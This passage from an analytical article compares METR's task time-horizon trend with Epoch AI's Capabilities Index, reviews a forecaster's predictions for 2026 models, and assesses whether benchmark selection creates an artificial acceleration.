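METR's original horizons show a speedup close to the ECI's. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 5 to 30 minutes, doubling about every eight months. Between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 22 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, doubling about every four months. This is roughly a twofold speedup, though four models are too few for a precise ratio.

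Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear, so the ECI shows no sign of a second acceleration in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 points in June, and no model in the September data had beaten it, although the trend line had reached 165 by late August. Earlier records have lasted longer, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Predicting horizons before METR measured them

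In February 2026, a forecaster on the EA Forum used the ECI to predict METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the models' abilities using ten benchmarks of agentic work and difficult reasoning. The forecaster then used a regression to relate ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight models from 2025, giving the most able models up to twice as much weight as the least able.

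The regression put GPT-5.3 Codex close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, and Opus 4.6 far higher. The Opus 4.6 estimate was high mainly because the model had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected both companies of publishing the results that flattered their models, and guessed 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 8.7 for Opus 4.6.

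Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Its strong result on ARC-AGI-2 made that benchmark look easier, while SWE-bench Pro looked harder. Adding its scores and refitting moved Opus 4.6 from above GPT-5.3 Codex to slightly below it, even though neither model's own scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an estimated time horizon of 11 hours.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 hours after correcting its fitting code. Its corrected estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex was 5.8 hours. The forecaster's guesses were therefore about a quarter too low for Opus 4.6 and 40% too high for GPT-5.3 Codex. These errors are small compared with METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6. But the first regression had correctly predicted that Opus 4.6 would be well ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, and both the forecaster's adjustment and the additional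 data made that prediction worse.

Epoch AI's own scores would also have put the models in the wrong order. In the September data, GPT-5.3 Codex has 156.2 points and Opus 4.6 has 155.0. At five points per doubling, GPT-5.3 Codex should have a horizon about a fifth longer than Opus 4.6's, but METR's estimate is less than half as long. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was also twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. The ECI scores of those two models differ by less than two points.

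A single score can't show how models' strengths differ. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. METR's tasks are mostly software, so horizon estimates based on the ECI are probably too low for Claude models. The ECI is more useful for following the trend across many models than for predicting which one METR will rank first.

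Restricting the comparison to one company's models reduces this problem. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* related those scores to METR's 50% horizons with an R² above 0.99 and predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same relation suggested about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both predictions exceed TH1.1's 16-hour limit, so METR's suite can't test them.

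Anthropic's index also raised the possibility of a new acceleration. Todd reports that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on that index. But when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and compared them with other companies' models, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. Todd thought Anthropic might simply have caught up. The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on where the trend is split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, gives speedups from 1.86 to 4.3 times for three possible split points within a few months of each other.

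Even so, METR has used this index where its own tasks are too short. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI for the benchmark trend, according to Globaia.

### A possible shared artifact

Some people have taken the ECI as confirmation of METR's faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that predicted a slowdown from training costs, used the ECI as a "sanity check" and noted that progress on both measures had roughly doubled in speed. A critic replied in August 2026 that both accelerations may come from the same flaw in how people choose tests.

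Benchmark developers design their tests to distinguish between current models. In 2024, they released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models were about to improve most. The critic calculated that benchmarks released since then have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. By adding them, Epoch AI may have given those skills more weight in the index, so that its growth would speed up even if general AI ability had grown steadily.

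The critic sees a similar change within METR's suite, from SWAA's single-step tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. A small gain in reliability makes a large difference when a task has many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Models could therefore seem to improve faster once their measured progress depends on HCAST.

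The argument about the ECI is plausible. Higher discrimination alone shouldn't inflate the scores, because the formula accounts for it. But the formula assumes that every benchmark measures the same general ability and has a success curve of the same shape. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models don't fit the first assumption. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models heavily. WeirdML, which kept the same tasks throughout, is the only measure that didn't accelerate.

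The argument about METR's suite doesn't fit the dates. No SWAA task takes more than 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, so the best models had moved beyond SWAA a year and a half before growth in METR's horizons sped up. METR also tests its models on a common suite, so new benchmarks can't change its trend the way they might change the ECI's. METR's choice of tasks still matters, as the change from TH1 to TH1.1 showed.

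METR's acceleration therefore probably isn't an artifact of the join between SWAA and HCAST, but the ECI is weaker confirmation than the two matching graphs suggest. Both measures depend heavily on the skills that companies train hardest, so both would show a speedup even if it were limited to those skills. Refitting the ECI with a fixed set of benchmarks would show how much of its acceleration came from adding new benchmarks. However, it is difficult to find benchmarks hard enough to distinguish between the models of 2026 but easy enough to distinguish between those of 2023.
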